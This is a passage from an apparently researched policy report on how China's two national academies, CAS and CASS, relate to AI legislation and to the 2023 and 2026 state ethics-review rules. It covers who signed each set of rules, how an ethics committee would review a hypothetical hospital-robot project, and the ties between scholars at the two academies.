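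Scholars at CASS do not agree on how quickly a general law should come. China Daily published excerpts from a joint interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS Institute of Law and Dai Xin of Peking University in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). The excerpts favour rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready, but they combine the two scholars' answers, so it is unclear how far this is Zhi's view. Wang Yi, at the same institute as Zhi, argues for a dedicated AI law now. Wang's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) proposes that the law's main purpose should be to build trust, because a law that only trades off efficiency, safety and innovation will never satisfy all three. The model law, drafted by one CASS group, therefore cannot be taken as the academy's position.

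No enacted national rule clearly draws on the model law. China has no National AI Office, and the Cyberspace Administration leads a group of regulators, much as it did in 2023. The main national rules on AI, as Legal 500 describes them, do not include a general permit like the one in the model law. They do require filing, but that requirement dates from 2022, so the model law's drafters borrowed it from the regulators. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI and strengthening ethics and risk prevention, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The 2026 ethics-review rules most resemble the model law because they require extra checks on high-risk projects, but many countries' AI rules do something similar.

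Local legislation has more in common with the model law. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Outlook Weekly, surveys AI regulations that Jiangsu, Guangdong and several cities were preparing in October 2026. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would let companies try out uncertain technologies within set limits, similar to the "regulatory sandbox" in Article 56 of the model law. Hangzhou's draft has a chapter on open source, and Jiangsu's would give people a right to an explanation of important algorithmic decisions, as Article 36 of the model law would. The article does not connect these drafts to CASS. Some of the ideas are also older than the model law, since Shenzhen and Shanghai already had stricter rules for high-risk AI in 2022.

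Little of the data protection draft that CASS led in 2005 survived in the 2021 law, which is a reason to expect only modest influence from the model AI law. Zhou Hanhua, the CASS scholar who later described the 2005 effort to DigiChina, had also called for a new agency to protect personal data, but lawmakers gave the coordinating job to the Cyberspace Administration. They could easily reject the model law's National AI Office too. The model law has one advantage over the 2005 text because its drafters have kept revising it. It may have the most influence through smaller provisions, such as those on open source and liability, which lawmakers could adopt without taking power from any ministry.

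### CASS scholars outside law

CASS's work on AI also extends to philosophy and international relations. The philosopher of technology Duan Weiwen was an expert adviser to Yang's July 2026 Fudan University report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence. Zeng Yi is also concerned with superintelligence, and the subject is not exclusive to either academy. Lang Ping, of CASS's Institute of World Economics and Politics, studies the international politics of cyberspace and digital technology, including how states compete over AI and what common rules they might accept.

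## State ethics-review rules: both academies in 2023, one in 2026

China's ethics-review rules are in force, unlike the model law. They require a committee or an outside service centre to check the ethical risks of certain research projects and decide whether the projects may go ahead. Both academies signed the general rules of 2023, which cover all of science and technology, but only CAS signed the separate 2026 rules for AI.

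### The names under the three texts

The general ethics-review rules date from 7 September 2023. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an English translation, lists ten co-issuing bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules for AI alone, which listed eleven bodies, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

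Ten bodies issued the final AI measures, dated 20 March 2026. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists all ten and links to the industry ministry's notice. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), on the financial news site GMT8 Press, is a translation of the notice with the same ten names at the end. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), on the central government's website, also gives the number as ten.

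| Body | 2023 general rules | 2025 AI draft | 2026 AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CASS | Yes | No | No |
| Ministries of science, industry and agriculture; National Health Commission; China Association for Science and Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Education | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering; science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission | Yes | No | No |
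| National Development and Reform Commission; People's Bank of China; Cyberspace Administration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Culture and Tourism; National Financial Regulatory Administration | No | Yes | No |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the military committee left the list along with CASS, and the state planning agency, the central bank and the internet regulator joined it. The industry ministry replaced the science ministry as the lead.

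The 2026 measures took effect the day they were issued, but the industry ministry did not publish them until 2 April, almost two weeks later.

### How a project at a CAS institute gets approved

If a CAS institute wants to develop a system that steers a hospital robot without a human operator, the project leader applies to the institute's AI ethics committee. The application must explain the algorithm, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. It must also include a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. An institute without a suitable committee can send the application to a service centre instead. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the full procedure in an unofficial English translation.

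At least five committee members must attend the meeting, including people with backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Five is the quorum, though SESEC gives it as the size of the committee. The 2023 rules, which fill any gaps in the 2026 measures, require at least seven members, some of them from outside the institute. They also require two-thirds of the members present to approve a decision, so four must agree at a meeting of five.

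The committee considers whether the project benefits people and is fair, how far users can control the system, how transparent it is, whether anyone could trace responsibility afterwards, and whether it protects privacy. Control would probably matter most for the hospital robot. The committee would have to ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, and whether staff can step in while it is running.

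The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. Complex cases can take longer. The Chinese text, which the CAS Institute of Physics reprinted in its integrity newsletter *清风物语* (2026), requires another review after changes, but Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", which sounds as though the project has passed. A project leader who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven.

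The hospital robot would need expert re-examination as well as the institute's approval. Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks are on a published list of projects that require this second review. The list also covers human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

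For these projects, a government department convenes a panel of at least five respected specialists, including experts in ethics and law. Nobody from the committee that approved the project may take part, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. The panel checks whether the committee followed the rules and whether its judgement was reasonable. The department reports back within 30 days, and the institute's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The two deadlines add up to 60 days, not counting extensions or the institute's time to prepare its second application.

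It is unclear which department would do this for a CAS institute. The 2026 measures assign research institutions that belong directly to central state bodies to the "relevant competent departments" of the State Council, but do not specify whether CAS is one of those departments. The 2022 rules from CAS's Party leadership group assign the job to the academy's own ethics committee. If CAS still follows those rules, one part of the academy would check another part's decision.

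Once work on the robot begins, the committee has to review it about every six months. For projects not on the list, the usual limit between reviews is 12 months. The committee can suspend or end a project if the risks change. The institute must also enter a listed project in a national register and report on it every year.

In a public emergency, the review should normally take no more than 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-examination, the institute should finish its own review within 36 hours.

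Many commercial chatbots may be exempt from expert-panel review. The measures allow an exemption when a system already needs registration, filing or a permit and that process includes an ethics check. A CAS laboratory that studies a persuasive model in-house does not have to file with the internet regulator, so it could need a panel review when a chatbot company does not. How often this happens will depend on whether officials accept the filing as an ethics check.

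### What changed between the draft and the final text

The final AI measures are stricter than the 2025 draft in several places. They add a separate privacy criterion for committees, which covers the collection, storage and use of data, and make privacy one of the guiding principles. They also move human well-being to the top, whereas the draft mentioned it only in its last criterion, along with staff qualifications.

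The draft required only organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee. The final text instead refers to the 2023 rules, which require a committee at any organisation that works on AI and whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs slightly overstates this requirement when it says that every organisation developing AI must have one. The final text also bars a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. The draft did not, so a centre could have checked its own work.

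The final version weakened the risk assessment. In CSET's translation of the draft, applicants were to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final version mentions only the expected use. The hospital robot's developers would clearly have to consider whether it might run into a patient, but they might not have to consider whether someone could use its cameras to spy on patients unless the committee asked.

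Neither version sets penalties of its own. The draft named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The final text also names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives officials more ways to punish a violation.

The list of high-risk projects hardly changed, and the 2025 version had already repeated, almost word for word, the last three of the seven entries on the 2023 list. The 2023 list also covers research such as altering the genes of human embryos. CASS had therefore already endorsed the categories that now determine which AI projects go to an expert panel.

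Officials are still working out how to apply the measures. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in regions that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported in August that CAICT, the ministry's think tank, was preparing a service centre to review projects and advise companies. Companies without their own committee may therefore deal with CAICT rather than either academy.

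### Why CAS signed and CASS did not

CAS runs laboratories that build AI, and it may have signed the 2026 measures simply to pass the rules on to them. No source explains how the government chose the signatories, so this is an inference from the notice that came with the measures. The ten signatories addressed the notice to provincial departments for industry, planning, education, science, agriculture, health and internet regulation, to local science associations, to branches of the central bank, and to "units affiliated to the Chinese Academy of Sciences". Every signatory has a matching group of offices or institutes on that list.

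CAS supervises its institutes closely on ethics. Under the 2022 Party group rules, each institute's ethics committee has to register with the academy's committee, renew the registration every three years and report every January. An institute without a registered committee may not take on projects in sensitive areas. The academy's committee can order an institute to correct problems, and it hears complaints from researchers whose appeals to their own institute have failed. CAS could use this system to enforce the 2026 measures without creating a new one.

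The same explanation would fit CASS signing in 2023 but not in 2026. The 2023 rules cover surveys and observational studies of people, and research that uses personal data. Social scientists routinely do such work, so the rules clearly affect CASS institutes. The 2026 AI measures probably affect far fewer of them.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering signed in 2023 even though it is mainly an advisory body of elected members and has no network of laboratories like that of CAS, so supervision cannot be the only reason a body signs. Supervision is still a more likely explanation for CASS's absence than a defeat over AI ethics, for which there is no evidence.

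An academy can also sign a rule without having written it. The science ministry published the draft of the 2023 rules that April, five months before the two academies signed the final text. According to the ministry's notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission also had to agree to them. The science ministry has the power to interpret the 2023 rules, and the industry ministry shares that power over the 2026 measures with other departments. CAS's signature is therefore weak evidence that its researchers shaped the text, and CASS scholars could have advised on the AI measures without their academy signing.

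Under the 2026 measures, the 2023 rules still govern the make-up of committees, the work of expert panels and anything else the measures do not cover. Much of AI ethics review in China therefore follows a text that CASS helped to issue.

### Contact and cooperation between the academies

The academies' clearest formal link is through their universities, UCAS and UCASS, which signed a framework agreement on strategic cooperation on 15 November 2019 (UCASS, 2019). A vice president of each academy spoke at the ceremony, so the agreement had senior support. But universities sign many such agreements, and this one is not evidence of joint work on AI. No joint AI centre or co-written paper on AI governance has been found, although a small project could easily be missed.

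The CAS ethics committee's website carries short comments from its own researchers and from outside experts, including CASS scholars. In March 2023 it published one from a scholar at the CASS Institute of Philosophy on the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Zeng Yi had signed. The scholar argued that a pause was a way to look for acceptable forms of research, not just a demand to stop. Earlier that month Qiu Renzong, also of CASS, had welcomed new medical rules that called people in studies "research participants" instead of "subjects". CAS evidently values CASS philosophers' views on ethics, but publishing their comments is not the same as running a joint project.

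National committees have included people from both academies, though not always at the same time. In March 2019 the science ministry set up a seven-member expert committee on AI governance. Four members came from universities, two from the companies JD.com and Megvii, and one, Zeng Yi, from CAS. The membership list published by DigiChina shows nobody from CASS. The ministry had not limited the committee to engineers, since one member came from a university of political science and law.

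That June the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". They called for gradually making systems auditable and traceable by outsiders, and for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI. CASS had no member on the committee that wrote them, but it may still have had a say, since the committee also took suggestions from outsiders.

People from both academies have served in the national science-ethics system. AI-HSS (2025), an institute at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, describes Sun Chunchen of the CASS Institute of Philosophy as a member of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Zeng has sat on that committee's AI panel since 2020, according to BrainCog. Under the 2023 rules, the science ministry should consult the committee on important questions about supervising ethics reviews. A CASS scholar on the committee therefore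 has a formal way to influence the system, even if CASS doesn't sign a particular rule.

In a December 2025 lecture, Sun called for more concrete ethics reviews that treat different kinds of research differently. The AI measures that followed three months later treat high-risk projects differently, as the 2023 rules and the August 2025 draft already did, so the idea cannot have come from the lecture. There is also no sign that Sun and Zeng have worked on AI together.

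People from the two academies have come closest to joint work on AI governance through the World Internet Conference. Zeng became co-chair of its specialised committee on AI in 2024. Duan Weiwen and the four contributors from CAS's university worked on its November 2026 report, but the list of names does not show whether they wrote any part of it together.
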